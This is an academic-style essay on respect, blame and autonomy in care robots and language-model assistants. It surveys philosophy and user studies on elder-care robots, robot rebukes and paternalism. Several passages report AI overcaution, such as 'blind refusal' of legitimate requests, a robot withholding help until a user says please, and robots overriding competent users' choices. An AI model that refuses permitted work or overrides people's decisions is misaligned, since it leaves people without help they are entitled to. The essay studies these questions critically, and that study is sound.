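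They derive three groups of duties from this. An AI agent should affirm people's sense of autonomy, competence and self-worth. For instance, it should not act for someone without permission, and it should wait for people to ask for extra help. It should not use baby talk unless they want it, and it should say sorry only if it will change what it does.

Alberts and colleagues reject Babushkina's account for language models because designers cannot fully control what these models produce, and because users may feel disrespected whatever anyone intended. In earlier research, people described self-checkout machines that shamed them in public and apps that congratulated them on trivial achievements. They knew that the machine and its designer probably meant no offence, but they still tended to say that "it" had been rude or patronising. This shows how people experience machines, but not that they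 are right to call them rude, since people also shout at jammed printers without thinking the printers deserve it.

Alberts and colleagues therefore rest their case on harm. They draw on a psychological theory that people everywhere need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others, and do worse when they don't. Designers can measure whether people feel autonomous, but people can feel this way even when a decision has been taken from them. Suppose a robot politely asks a woman whether she would like honey on her porridge, then crushes a pill into it without telling her. She still feels in charge of her breakfast. Alberts and colleagues would condemn this, since they forbid manipulation and acting without permission, but her feelings do not explain why it is wrong. It must be wrong because the decision was hers, whether or not she ever finds out that the robot made it for her.

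The behaviourist conception is less superficial than it first seems once it includes deception of that kind. "Conduct" has to cover everything a robot does, including what it puts in the porridge and what data it sends to its manufacturer. Van Kleek and colleagues suspect that the greatest barrier to trusting smart devices is that users cannot tell whose interests come first. A robot that is charming all day but sells recordings of the conversation has not behaved respectfully, even if it looks respectful to someone who sees only part of what it does.

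### Norms that companies address to the model

Alberts and colleagues suggest putting duties of respect into a "constitution", a set of written principles that a language model uses to criticise and correct its own output. Developers already write norms like these.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, written mainly for Claude to read. In it, Anthropic directs Claude not to demean users in ways they would not want, even if the business that has deployed it tells it to. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. The constitution also warns against lecturing people who have not asked for moral advice, and says Claude should treat people as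 intelligent adults who can judge what is good for them.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave, mostly in sentences about what "the assistant" should do. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI rules out using the models to undermine human autonomy. It also wants its models to treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.

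One could read both documents as product specifications, that is, as ought-to-be norms, like a manufacturer's requirement that the outside of a toaster stay cool. If a model starts patronising people, the company will retrain it, much as a manufacturer would redesign the toaster, and will have to explain itself to customers and regulators.

But a toaster cannot apply its specification to new cases. Suppose a nursing home instructs a robot to praise residents for finishing their vegetables. A model that has learned a norm against demeaning people may recognise that this would be condescending, even though no engineer anticipated the case. The norm then guides the model roughly as it would guide a new member of staff, who also has to work out how it applies to situations nobody has mentioned. Anthropic explains its reasons to Claude at length and hopes that Claude will come to endorse the values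 as its own, which would be pointless with a toaster.

It is harder to establish whether a model's stated endorsement of the values is genuine, because the company trained it on the text and could retrain it if it disagreed. For now, the norms seem to work both as guidance to an agent and as a specification that a company must answer for. A behaviourist can accept both descriptions, since they belong to different levels of abstraction. Someone who thinks a duty binds only those who can be at fault for breaking it will accept only the description of the norms as a company's specification.

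### Acting for the right reasons

A nurse might accept a patient's refusal because the decision belongs to the patient, or because arguing would make the nurse late. She deserves credit only in the first case. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, adopts the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that people deserve moral praise when they act for the reasons that make the action right, and argues that algorithms never do. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy groceries, but it responds to the person's struggle as an instruction, not as a reason to help. It does not want to relieve the person's aching arms and has no idea what aching arms feel like. Similarly, an algorithm that finds vulnerable people for a worthless college to recruit does not wonder whether it should, and cannot resign.

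Floridi and Sanders would reply that this concerns praise and blame, which they never wanted to extend to robots. Parents tell a small child that hitting is wrong well before they hold the child responsible for it, so we can judge conduct morally without asking whether anyone deserves praise or blame. Véliz answers that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. The dispute is partly about what should be called a "moral agent", which may not matter to the patient. She has a claim to have her refusal accepted, and a nurse can satisfy that claim while thinking about something else.

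Still, the nurse's motives matter as a safeguard, just as the indifferent company's did, because she may bully the patient when that is quicker. Véliz makes a similar point about rules. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it never to make people cry, but then it would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but the robot will still be following a substitute for morality that fails in some case nobody foresaw.

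The behaviourist can treat these as predictions about conduct and test them by changing the facts, for example by checking whether the robot still accepts the refusal if the patient has mistaken the pill for someone else's, or if she is delirious. A robot whose behaviour changes with the morally relevant facts, and not with irrelevant ones, responds to reasons in at least one clear sense. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls a capacity of this kind "regulative control" and makes it one part of responding to moral reasons. Semler is not a behaviourist, and describes Floridi and Sanders's criteria as highly revisionary. Her own criteria include beliefs, desires, moral concepts and moral understanding, but she argues that none of these requires consciousness. If a machine believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and helps for that reason,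 it has acted for a moral reason.

Véliz also wrote that algorithms can only be programmed, not persuaded with good reasons. This is no longer a safe description of how machines behave. If a resident explains to a robot that runs on a language model why she wants her door shut during prayers, the robot may well start leaving it shut at other private moments too. Véliz could reply that the robot has merely taken in the resident's explanation as another instruction. To defend that reply, Véliz has to point to something other than the robot's behaviour, which for her is its lack of feeling.

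### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which would give to charity, keep promises and insult people just as we do, without feeling guilt, sympathy or pain. She thinks existing algorithms resemble them, although they match us only in certain tasks. She argues that a being without feelings cannot value anything, since its "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached, and that a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie does so, it is doubtful that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain.

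Semler replies that we constantly understand the moral importance of experiences we have not had. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee. We can know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without having any idea what its suffering is like. A machine could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain interferes with everything else they are trying to do, and that causing it is usually wrong, and would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels.

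Véliz anticipates part of this, since she requires only *some* experience of pleasure and pain, which we then extend to other cases. Semler asks why so little experience should be decisive. Having been sad does not give someone an understanding of depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. Yet everyone in Semler's examples has felt something, as she admits, and no known being has moral understanding without any experience. Semler's argument shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the question.

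Psychopaths look like better evidence, because they are often intelligent but lack guilt and sympathy. Véliz takes them to show that intelligence without moral emotion does not produce a moral agent. But psychopaths may understand morality and not care about it, in which case they are still moral agents, but bad ones. They also have other problems controlling their behaviour, so it is hard to know how much of their bad conduct comes from the missing emotions.

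A zombie, which has no conscious experience, is less of a problem for a theory of respectful conduct than it may seem. By definition it would treat the patient exactly as a considerate nurse does in every possible situation, so a behaviourist will say that it treats her with respect. Anyone who disagrees has to say what the patient is missing. The answer may be that nobody there cares about her, as with the friend who took money to visit, but caring matters less in someone who brings her pills than in a friend. Even if the robot did treat her as respectfully as the nurse does, that would not settle whether it may do everything the nurse may do.

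Véliz also shares the practical worry that companies could blame their machines, and adds that punishing a machine that values nothing would be only for show. The behaviourist can answer that calling the robot the source of an evil does not excuse its maker, just as calling a dog vicious does not excuse its owner. Floridi and Sanders would modify, isolate or delete a harmful robot, much as people raise the banks of a river that floods. But they also recommend their view partly because a program's behaviour is often hard to trace to any particular human, and a manufacturer's lawyers could cite that argument to deny the company's responsibility.

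## The standing of a rule-following robot among people: rebuke, blame and what is owed in return

A nurse who behaves decently has standing among her colleagues. She may tell one of them that he was wrong to mock a patient, and if he answers with an insult, he wrongs her. It is less clear what standing a robot gains by following the same rules. People might have reason to put up with its criticism without owing it courtesy, or the reverse.

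### Standing that depends on how people relate to the robot

Most philosophers who ask whether anyone can wrong a robot start from its properties, such as whether it can suffer, and few think current robots have the relevant ones. As Nyholm explains, John Danaher would give moral consideration to any robot that consistently behaves like a being with moral status, whatever goes on inside it. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel take a relational view instead of looking for qualifying properties. They think a robot's moral standing depends on whether people treat it with moral consideration, or are disposed to, and so welcome it into the moral community.

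When Sony announced in 2014 that it would stop updating older AIBO robot dogs, some Japanese owners took this to mean their pets would die, and people held funerals for the machines. Christopher Wareham defends a version of the relational view that draws on Ubuntu, a southern African tradition in which we become persons through other persons. A baby becomes a person partly because adults talk to it and count it as one, and Wareham thinks a social robot could become a person in the same way. Cindy Friedman also draws on Ubuntu, but she is warier of robots. She argues that nobody could become fully human through robots alone, because relations with them lack real reciprocity and solidarity.

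One objection to the relational view is that being treated as a person does not make something a person. A doll does not become a child's sister because the child treats it as one for years. Vincent Müller thinks that someone who damages a robot may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the robot, just as no one can wrong a toaster. A worse problem for the view is that people have often refused to treat other people as persons. Slave owners excluded the people they enslaved from the moral community, but those people still had full moral standing.

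Ho adds in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* that people are by default in interpersonal relationships with each other, while a robot enters one only if somebody chooses to have one with it. He compares this to adoption, where parent and child have reason to look after each other only after the adoption. One resident's fondness for a robot therefore creates no obligations for a neighbour who sees it as equipment.

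Relationalists can accept the comparison and argue that it supports their view, since an adopted daughter really is a daughter because a family took her in. They can also say that slave owners ought to have welcomed the people they excluded, but they then have to explain why, and the natural explanation is that those people could think and suffer. Adoption likewise creates duties to the child because the child already has needs. A couple who signed adoption papers for a teddy bear would owe the bear nothing. Relationships may well add to what we owe someone, but it is doubtful that they could be the whole source of it.

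In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a robot that looked like a spider, a pair of legs or a human. How human the robot looked determined whether viewers extended moral consideration to it, while their moral outlook affected how they reasoned about it. If standing comes from responses like these, a company could give its robot more standing by putting the same software in a more human-looking body.

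### Norms that come with the robot's role

Role ethics is another way to avoid arguing about inner properties, since it bases what someone ought to do on the roles they occupy, such as parent, teacher or friend. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Gunkel (2020) welcomes this approach because most work in robot ethics gets stuck on the criteria for being an individual moral agent.

The fullest proposal is Confucian. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) treats friendship, one of the five model relationships in classical Confucianism, as a useful model for robots that keep someone company over a long period, as in elder care. A Confucian friend who sees you doing wrong should remonstrate with you, and it would be a moral failing just to keep you happy. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a companion robot must be willing to rebuke its user, even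 when doing so is impolite. They hope that the user will feel ashamed and gradually learn to examine her own conduct without the robot's help.

This does not require the robot to care about anyone. Zhu and colleagues think that a robot can help people reflect on themselves even if it cannot reflect on itself. The role could therefore supply an ought-to-be norm, that a companion robot ought to be the kind of robot that does not let cruelty pass. A role can also give a robot obligations without giving it claims on others. Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?* describes Tae Wan Kim's Confucian proposal to assign robots "rites", meaning role obligations, instead of rights.

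It is questionable, though, whether a robot can fill the role of a friend. A human friend who criticises you risks the friendship and has to listen when you criticise her, whereas a robot risks nothing. Elder, in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, links this worry to the Confucian "rectification of names", which requires people to act as their roles demand and to apply the names of roles correctly. If robots are not people, perhaps nobody should call one a friend. Elder replies that Confucians do not think persons exist independently of their roles, so excluding robots in advance might beg the question. Elder adds that we could learn something even from a robot that fills a role in a cartoonish way.

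Elder also describes evidence that shame can get in the way of learning. Students who got a teacher's comments on a draft often took them as a personal attack and changed little. When they thought the comments came from an impersonal program, they rewrote much more and treated it as a game to win. In another study, language learners with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on and improved significantly over time, possibly because they were less embarrassed to try. These studies were about learning to write and speak, and Elder still sees a use for shame in moral development. But a robot that became good at shaming people would lose the advantage it may have over a human carer when helping someone in the bathroom.

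There is little direct evidence that a robot can teach people to live up to their roles. In *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared robots that appealed to rules with robots that appealed to roles. They tentatively concluded that appeals to roles may work better when people also do reflective exercises, and that a chance to practise afterwards may help.

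### Ho's argument that a robot's blame is always meddling

Ho denies that a robot has the standing to blame anyone. He relies on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame. In this account, you blame a person when you judge that what they did shows something about them that impairs your relationship, and you then understand the relationship differently. If a friend passes on your secrets, for example, you might stop confiding in her.

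Ho imagines a couple, Will and Lizzy, arguing in a shopping mall about whether to buy a luxury item. Kate, a passer-by, tells Will that he should listen to his wife, and he answers that it is none of her business. Will is right, because the argument has not impaired any relationship between the couple and Kate. In a second version, the couple argue so loudly that they disrespect everyone nearby, including Kate, so she may blame them.

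Then Ho replaces Kate with a robot whose owner has sent it to the shops. It tells the couple not to argue so loudly. Ho thinks this is still meddling, however loud they are, because the robot is not a person and so their noise does not disrespect it. Plenty of human passers-by have no relationship with the couple either, but they could form one and the robot could not. There is therefore always a reason against using robots to blame people, though other reasons can outweigh it. Ho is discussing robots without feelings, consciousness or a sense of self, and he would exempt a robot that was a person. (He makes a related argument against paternalism by robots.)

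People often blame others for wrongs done to somebody else. If Will hit Lizzy, Kate could condemn him, although he had done nothing to her. Scanlon can explain this because he thinks all people stand in a moral relationship with one another. On Ho's account, a robot stands outside that relationship, so it lacks the standing to blame Will. But if the robot shouted at Will to stop, its lack of standing would hardly matter compared with the need to protect Lizzy.

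"Meddling" may also be the wrong word. On Scanlon's definition, a robot with no relationships cannot blame anyone, because it has no relationship to revise. It can only utter words that people use for blaming. A robot that says it is disappointed in Will seems to do wrong by pretending to have been injured. The objection would then apply only to some remarks. It would not apply if the robot told Will that his wife was close to tears, because the robot would not be pretending to anything.

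Ho's comparison with adoption also suggests an exception. Suppose a man who has lived with a robot for three years asks it to tell him whenever he is unkind to his daughter. He has given it a place in his life, so he could hardly answer its criticism by saying it was none of the robot's business. Zhu and colleagues could build their demanding companion for people who want one, but that would not entitle the robot to criticize the man's visitors.

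### Whether a robot may report a broken rule

The robot in the mall could tell Will and Lizzy that the management asks visitors to keep their voices down. This statement only has to be true and relevant. Like a printed sign, it is not blame in Scanlon's sense and requires no relationship with the couple. If the management put the robot there to say it, Will can take any complaint to them. Ho accepts that people can express goodwill through a robot, so presumably they can also make a reasonable request through one. How the robot speaks still matters, because announcing Will's third offence to the whole food court would humiliate him even if the robot didn't blame him.

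If the robot tells somebody else instead, it matters whether that person has any claim to know. It seems acceptable for the robot to tell a security guard about the shouting, because keeping order is the guard's job. But messaging Will's mother that he will not let Lizzy buy a handbag would be far more intrusive than Kate's remark, even though the message is accurate and blames no one. A report can therefore avoid Ho's argument and still be meddling in the ordinary sense.

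It is often unclear who has such a claim in a home. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a robot works for the person in front of it, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. They also ask whether people will see it as a witness with some moral authority or distrust it as a tool of distant authorities, and whether they can or should keep secrets from it. Human therapists and carers have professional boundaries for such conflicts. A robot has no private life to keep separate from its work, but it may be able to watch unseen and send what it records over a network.

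If a resident tells her robot that she smokes in the garden, against the home's rules, the robot may remind her of the rule. If it tells the manager, it betrays her confidence, unless someone had clearly told her beforehand that it reports such things. If she is smoking beside her neighbour's oxygen cylinder, the danger to the neighbour is reason enough to tell someone at once.

### Robots that weaken a norm by asking a question

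People can read approval into a robot's neutral reply, which is a problem for a designer who wants the robot to keep out of moral matters. In *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) describes two experiments he ran with Tom Williams on robots that ask for clarification. Many dialogue systems ask as soon as a command is ambiguous, before checking whether the command is acceptable. If someone tells such a robot to punch the student and there are two students, it asks which one. It might refuse once it had a name, but the question would already have made it sound willing.

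In the first experiment, 60 Americans read about a robot in front of two computers, both important laboratory equipment. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, and how permissible the robot would think it was, on scales from 1 to 7. Then 31 of them imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer, and the robot asking whether they meant the left one or the right one. The other 29 imagined the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then answered the questions again.

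The ratings rose more among those who had imagined the order to destroy. They became more inclined to think that the robot saw nothing wrong with it and that it was permissible. Jackson measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. The factor was about 9,400 for what people thought the robot believed and 107 for what they believed themselves, both above the 100 usually considered decisive.

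In the second experiment, people watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. One group saw an order to knock over a computer, and another saw an order to inspect. Among the 58 people in the analysis, both ratings changed by about one standard deviation more in the first group, a large effect.

The robot's question may have caused only part of this. As Jackson points out, people also saw a human give the order, and may have assumed that a polite colleague had a good reason to want a computer on the floor. Neither experiment had a group that saw the order without the robot's reply. People answered right after the exchange, so their answers do not show whether anyone would think or act differently the next day.

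Jackson and Williams later built a robot that checks whether each possible meaning of a command is acceptable before it asks anything. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), they report that people found its reply more appropriate than the usual clarifying question, and that the reply reinforced the norm or at least did not weaken it. This suggests that the robot's reply matters as well as the human's order. It also gives designers a reason to make the robot object, which could outweigh Ho's reason against blame. But the robot could protect the norm without blaming anyone, by saying that it cannot damage laboratory equipment.

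### How people judge a robot's objections

Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, tested how a robot should word an objection. They asked 31 people recruited from a university, with an average age of about 24, to play Riley, who is building a circuit with a colleague called Sam and a robot. While Sam is in the restroom, Riley makes one of four improper requests: to hand over the code Sam needs to collect his pay, to cheat on the task, to agree that Sam is incompetent, or to play a harmless prank on him. The robot gives one of four replies, which the researchers took from a theory of how people soften criticism. Every participant rated all 16 combinations on scales from 1 to 7.

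| Reply | What the robot does | Harshness | Likely effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Calls the request wrong and unacceptable | 4.95 | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Familiar | Calls Riley "friend" and teases about getting everyone into trouble | 3.27 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Formal | Apologises, then cites a duty to remind Riley what the team does not ask | 2.19 | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Vague | Expresses surprise at the request | 2.93 | 3.65 | 4.62 |

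Participants thought the two direct replies, blunt and formal, were more likely to work than the others, and they found the formal reply the most appropriate overall. They judged the blunt reply about as harsh as the requests deserved and all the others too polite. But when Riley disparaged Sam, the blunt reply scored only 4.45 for appropriateness, against 5.68 for the formal one. Mott and colleagues recommend bluntness for wrongs with material consequences, such as taking the pay code, and formality for social ones. Yet even for the pay code, participants found the formal reply about as appropriate as the blunt one.

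These results fit Ho's argument fairly well. The formal reply mostly reports a rule, while the familiar one presumes a friendship. Mott and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the robot lacked the status to be so familiar, or to rebuke anyone. But no human gave the same replies, and people might have disliked a teasing remark from a colleague too. In the formal reply, the robot also speaks of what "we" do on the team, so people did not seem to mind it talking like a member. The students who played Riley had nothing really at stake, and someone whose robot has caught him stealing may appreciate a tactful reply less than they did.

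Evidence on whether people accept a robot's authority is mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier work in which people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and protested more when a robot, rather than a human, kept them at a tedious task. But when people worked in a team with a human and a robot, whichever had authority influenced them more. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which a humanoid robot's refusals and signs of distress persuaded people to give up what they were doing.

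Recent work favours objections that include an explanation. *When Robots Say No* (2025) uses cases such as a supervisor who tells a robot to lift a crate that exceeds its rated load. The robot can say that it is worried about hurting someone, or that it cannot lift the crate safely but could fetch a dolly. Neither reply accuses the supervisor of anything, and explained refusals like these helped to sustain trust. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), on chatbots, cites findings that brief refusals frustrate users more than informative ones do. It also cites work on "blind refusal", in which a model declines to help someone evade a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd. A robot with this habit would be a poor moral companion, because if a nursing home forbade residents to phone their families after six, it would scold a woman for calling her son.

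### Whether people owe robots respect

A resident who swears at a nurse owes the nurse an apology. If she swears at a robot that has just corrected her, then on the relational view she may owe it one too, provided that she or the people around her have accepted it as one of them. According to the review *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots; Ethics, Agency and Anthropomorphism*, Nyholm himself thinks that we have no direct duties to robots until they have an inner life like that of a human or an animal, but that we should still treat some of them with restraint out of respect for human beings.

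People who watch someone abuse a robot often think about the abuser. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), viewers saw an attack on a two-legged robot as bullying and criticised the attackers. An attack on a four-legged robot disgusted some of them, and one participant felt ashamed of the human race. Robert Sparrow thinks that kicking a robot dog can reflect badly on a person's character, but that being kind to it cannot reflect well on anyone. On his view, the resident would have a reason not to swear at the robot but no reason to thank it.

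Kant argued similarly that we have no direct duties to animals, but that a man who is cruel to his dog becomes harder towards people. Applying this argument to robots requires evidence that people who are rude to machines become ruder to each other, and viewers' reactions to a video cannot provide it. People might also defer to robots too much. A woman who waited for her robot to finish talking before she went to the toilet would be showing too little respect for herself.

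Tigard (2023), in *On Respect for Robots*, argues more directly from Kant. On the usual reading of Kant, we must respect people because they have dignity, so a robot without dignity has no claim to respect. Tigard follows Oliver Sensen's revised reading, in which the requirement to respect others comes from the moral law that our own reason gives us, not from a prior value of dignity. If this reading is right, we can ask whether to respect a robot without first establishing that it has dignity. Tigard concludes that we may have good reasons to maintain respectful relations with some robots and AI systems.

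The revised reading removes an obstacle, but it is not enough to bring robots under the requirement, because Kantians still deny that a programmed machine has a rational will of its own. Tigard also needs a way to decide which robots to respect. If they are the ones that seem human, the manufacturer's choice of body matters again. Choosing the ones whose mistreatment would harm people makes the respect really for those people. Someone can also have a good reason to behave respectfully towards a thing that has no claim to respect, as when a visitor takes off his hat in a church whose religion he does not share. To show that the resident wronged her robot by swearing at it, a philosopher would still have to explain what the robot lost.

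## The view that the person's choice should prevail

People have something to lose when a robot stops accepting their decisions, even if nobody can wrong a robot. Some writers conclude that a robot may inform, remind and offer, but should leave a competent adult's decision alone. Liedo takes nearly the strongest form of this view, holding that a home robot for competent older adults should never act paternalistically without human supervision.

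### Why old age makes no difference

The most detailed defence came from ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, for older people living alone. The intended users were becoming frail and forgetful but could still make their own decisions. The robot could fetch things, give reminders and detect falls.

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) argued that older people have the same claim to run their own lives as any other adult. A middle-aged man who depends on his daughter for meals and laundry may still see a girlfriend she disapproves of. Younger people who are forgetful, or who can barely walk after an accident, also keep the right to make their own decisions. Others should therefore let an older woman make her own mistakes and take the consequences, unless she is cognitively impaired.

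Sorell and Draper thought that the person's choice might even determine what counts as an emergency. If a sensor detects that a woman has not taken a tablet, it could alert her instead of a remote carer, and she could then decide whether to take it. A fall need not be an emergency if the person who fell thinks she can cope.

They also distinguished autonomy from independence, the ability to act on one's choices without relying on others. A robot that fetches everything a woman asks for respects her autonomy, but she may become less independent if she stops walking to the kitchen. Their framework for care robots puts autonomy first when it conflicts with the other five values: independence, safety, privacy, social connectedness and enablement, which means helping people gain or regain abilities.

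Sorell and Draper made an exception for a user who orders a lifting robot to drop him from a high balcony. They argued that the robot should not comply even if he is competent, because it normally could not tell that he is. Applied generally, this reasoning would defeat the view that the person's choice should prevail, since a robot may be no better at telling whether someone who refuses a pill is competent. The reasoning is easier to defend in the balcony case, because a mistake would be irreversible and the robot itself would kill the user.

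### What potential users thought

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, asked whether potential users and carers would also put autonomy first. The project held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with 55 older people, 30 informal carers such as relatives, and 38 paid carers. The groups discussed four stories about people with a Care-O-bot.

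| Person | The dispute | What participants tended to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Marie, 78 | Walking would help her leg ulcers heal, but she ignores the robot's prompts and tells her nurse that she is moving more | Reminders that fit her routine, with the decision left to her |
| Frank, 89 | His daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum, and he says he is too old for new friends | Encouraging him to try it, then dropping the idea if he dislikes it |
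| Nina, 70 | She has been rude to her daughter and cleaners since her stroke, so the robot withholds help until she says please | Mixed views, with Dutch groups readier to have the robot encourage politeness |
| Louis, 75 | He falls about once a week but wants no alerts sent, and his daughters-in-law want to stop his online poker | An alert if he cannot get up; mixed views on the poker |

Participants usually tried to give some weight to everyone's interests. Older people looked for compromises, relatives relied on persuasion, and paid carers talked of negotiation, such as letting Marie schedule her walks around her television programmes. If these approaches failed, older participants tended to think the person's wishes should win, and relatives accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers conceded less, and one would have told Louis that fall alerts were the minimum condition for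 supporting him at home.

Some of the suggested persuasion was dishonest. In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues quote an older participant who suggested pretending to press the wrong button, so that Frank would seem to come across the forum by accident. Frank could still ignore the forum, but the trick works only if he does not know what his daughter is doing, so he cannot object. Anyone who thinks Frank's choice should prevail ought to reject the trick.

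Pressure bothered participants more when it came from a robot. They doubted that a robot could negotiate, and some feared that a tireless robot would wear a person down until she complied. Draper and Sorell therefore prefer a persuasive robot to a persistent one, but they warn that persuasion can also be patronising. Offering an arm to a man who won't walk in the park because he is afraid of tripping addresses his reason for refusing. But if he dislikes walking in the rain, offering to get wet with him doesn't address his reason, and it treats him like a child who only needs company to change his mind.

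Falls were the clearest exception to autonomy. The main view in every group was that the robot should call for help if Louis fell, whatever he had told it. Most would have given him time to get up first (a Dutch carer suggested ten minutes) and perhaps a choice of whom to alert, but would not have let him turn the alerts off.

This exception is partly compatible with putting autonomy first. After hours on a cold floor, Louis may be confused or unable to speak, and he may not have had this situation in mind when he refused alerts. The robot could ask whether he wants help and call someone if he does not answer. But participants seemed ready to send the alert even if Louis was clear-headed and still said no, which would put his safety above his choice.

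These discussions are better evidence of how people reason about such disputes than of how many hold each opinion. Draper and Sorell admit that they wrote the stories to bring out values they had already chosen, so it is not very surprising that participants mentioned those values.

### Holding people to an agreement

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) looked more closely at Marie in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* She sends the robot to the kitchen for water, although her nurse wants her to walk there with it. The question is whether the robot should refuse to go alone. Most participants wanted Marie to stay in charge, and some worried that she would become dehydrated if the robot refused. Bedaf and colleagues point out that obedience can also harm Marie, because a robot that does too much can erode the abilities she needs to keep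 living at home.

Many of the same participants assumed that Marie had agreed to have the robot, and concluded that she ought to cooperate with it. One compared ignoring it to visiting a doctor and not taking the prescribed medicine. Bedaf and colleagues find this inconsistent with saying that the user should always be in control, but the two views can be consistent, because people often exercise control by making commitments.

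Draper and Sorell would make such agreements explicit. Before a robot moved in, the provider would explain what it can do, ask which functions the person would find useful, and tell her how she could refuse or withdraw cooperation. She could normally veto sharing her data with particular people. If she repeatedly failed to keep the agreement, the provider would discuss the evidence with her and might take the robot away.

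Whether this respects her choice depends on her alternatives. A woman who needs the robot to stay out of a nursing home may agree to almost anything. Draper and colleagues accept that a reluctant user might put up with features she dislikes to keep the others, and reply that autonomous people often face difficult decisions. This reply is inadequate if the provider created the difficulty. If a robot can carry tea without recording how often its user stands up, the provider needs a good reason to insist on both.

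Missed medicine is a harder test of the priority of autonomy. Draper and Sorell recognise that alerting someone else might deny a competent adult the liberty other adults have not to follow a treatment. They still suggest that the robot should raise an alarm if the danger becomes significant, as it would after a fall. But Louis may be unable to call for help when he falls, whereas a woman who has considered her pill and refused it can ring her doctor whenever she likes. An alarm would take away her control over who knows what she has decided, without rescuing her from anything she couldn't escape herself.

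### How a robot can strengthen or weaken autonomy

Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, writes that social robots could make people more autonomous by helping them achieve more valuable ends, develop the skills and self-trust that autonomy requires, and make choices that are more authentically their own. For example, Sally, who cannot move around by herself, would like tea while she reads a novel. If she steered the robot to the kitchen by remote control, she would have more control over it but less time to read, so she gains autonomy by leaving the steering to the robot.

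Formosa also lists five dangers. People could achieve fewer valuable ends themselves, lose decision-making skills, or make less authentic choices because a robot manipulates or watches them. Their autonomy could become more vulnerable, for instance if they depend on a robot that a software update breaks. And a robot, or the company behind it, could disrespect their autonomy. Even a woman who has asked her robot to decide which phone calls deserve her attention loses some control over her life.

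How a person can stop the robot also matters. Formosa uses three categories from earlier work on robots that nudge people. A robot that gives advice about clothes only on request has an "opt in" design. One that calls an ambulance after a fall unless the user stops it within ten seconds is "opt out", and one that constantly sends its location to the manufacturer offers "no way out". In these terms, the ACCOMPANY participants wanted fall alerts with a delay but no way out. An opt-out design may give users less control than it seems to, because people tend to go along with automated systems uncritically.

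A similar distinction applies to nudges. If a robot tells a woman that she missed yesterday's pill too, it gives her something to think about. If it puts the pill beside her biscuit in the hope that she will swallow it out of habit, it bypasses her thinking. Formosa finds nudges that bypass thinking much more worrying, even when they are for the person's good.

More controversially, Formosa imagines a robot that detects overwhelming emotion from someone's face, speech and breath, and temporarily refuses to carry out a command with serious consequences. This could save a grieving man from deleting every photograph of his wife. But strong emotion is sometimes a good guide. A woman who orders her robot to call the police because her carer has just hit her is right to be upset, and the robot should not wait for her to calm down.

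The case for such a delay draws on procedural theories of autonomy, on which a choice is a person's own if she reached it in the right way, for example by critical reflection. Substantive theories also require her to have the right values. They can explain what is wrong when someone raised to be subservient sincerely endorses her own subservience. But they are risky for a robot to follow, because a robot that counted only good choices as autonomous would never have to accept a choice it judged to be bad.

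### Assumptions that designers build in

A robot can go against someone's wishes without disobeying an order. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) define "robot-mediated paternalism" as a robot's involvement in an action meant to benefit a user who does not know the aim or does not want it. They say "mediated" because the robot's behaviour results from a design process that people lead. The user may not want the robot's whole purpose, such as healthy eating, or only its method, as in their example of physically removing unhealthy food.

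Ghosh and colleagues are mainly concerned about ableism, meaning prejudice and discrimination against disabled people. Designers who think of disability as a defect for technology to fix may build what they imagine disabled people need. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of stair-climbing wheelchairs, which are impressive but impractical and leave buildings as inaccessible as before.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe María, who has trouble with her memory, sight and balance after a stroke. She refuses visits from a nurse and does not want to move into assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would send him alerts, but she thinks it is unnecessary. The robot's presence would be paternalistic if he imposed it on her, and its behaviour would be paternalistic if she accepted it but it then reported on her without her consent. Ghosh and colleagues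 want mother and son to decide together, and leave open what should happen if they cannot agree. If María is competent and her choice should prevail, it is fairly clear that Matthew should not put the robot in her home, though he can still telephone her.

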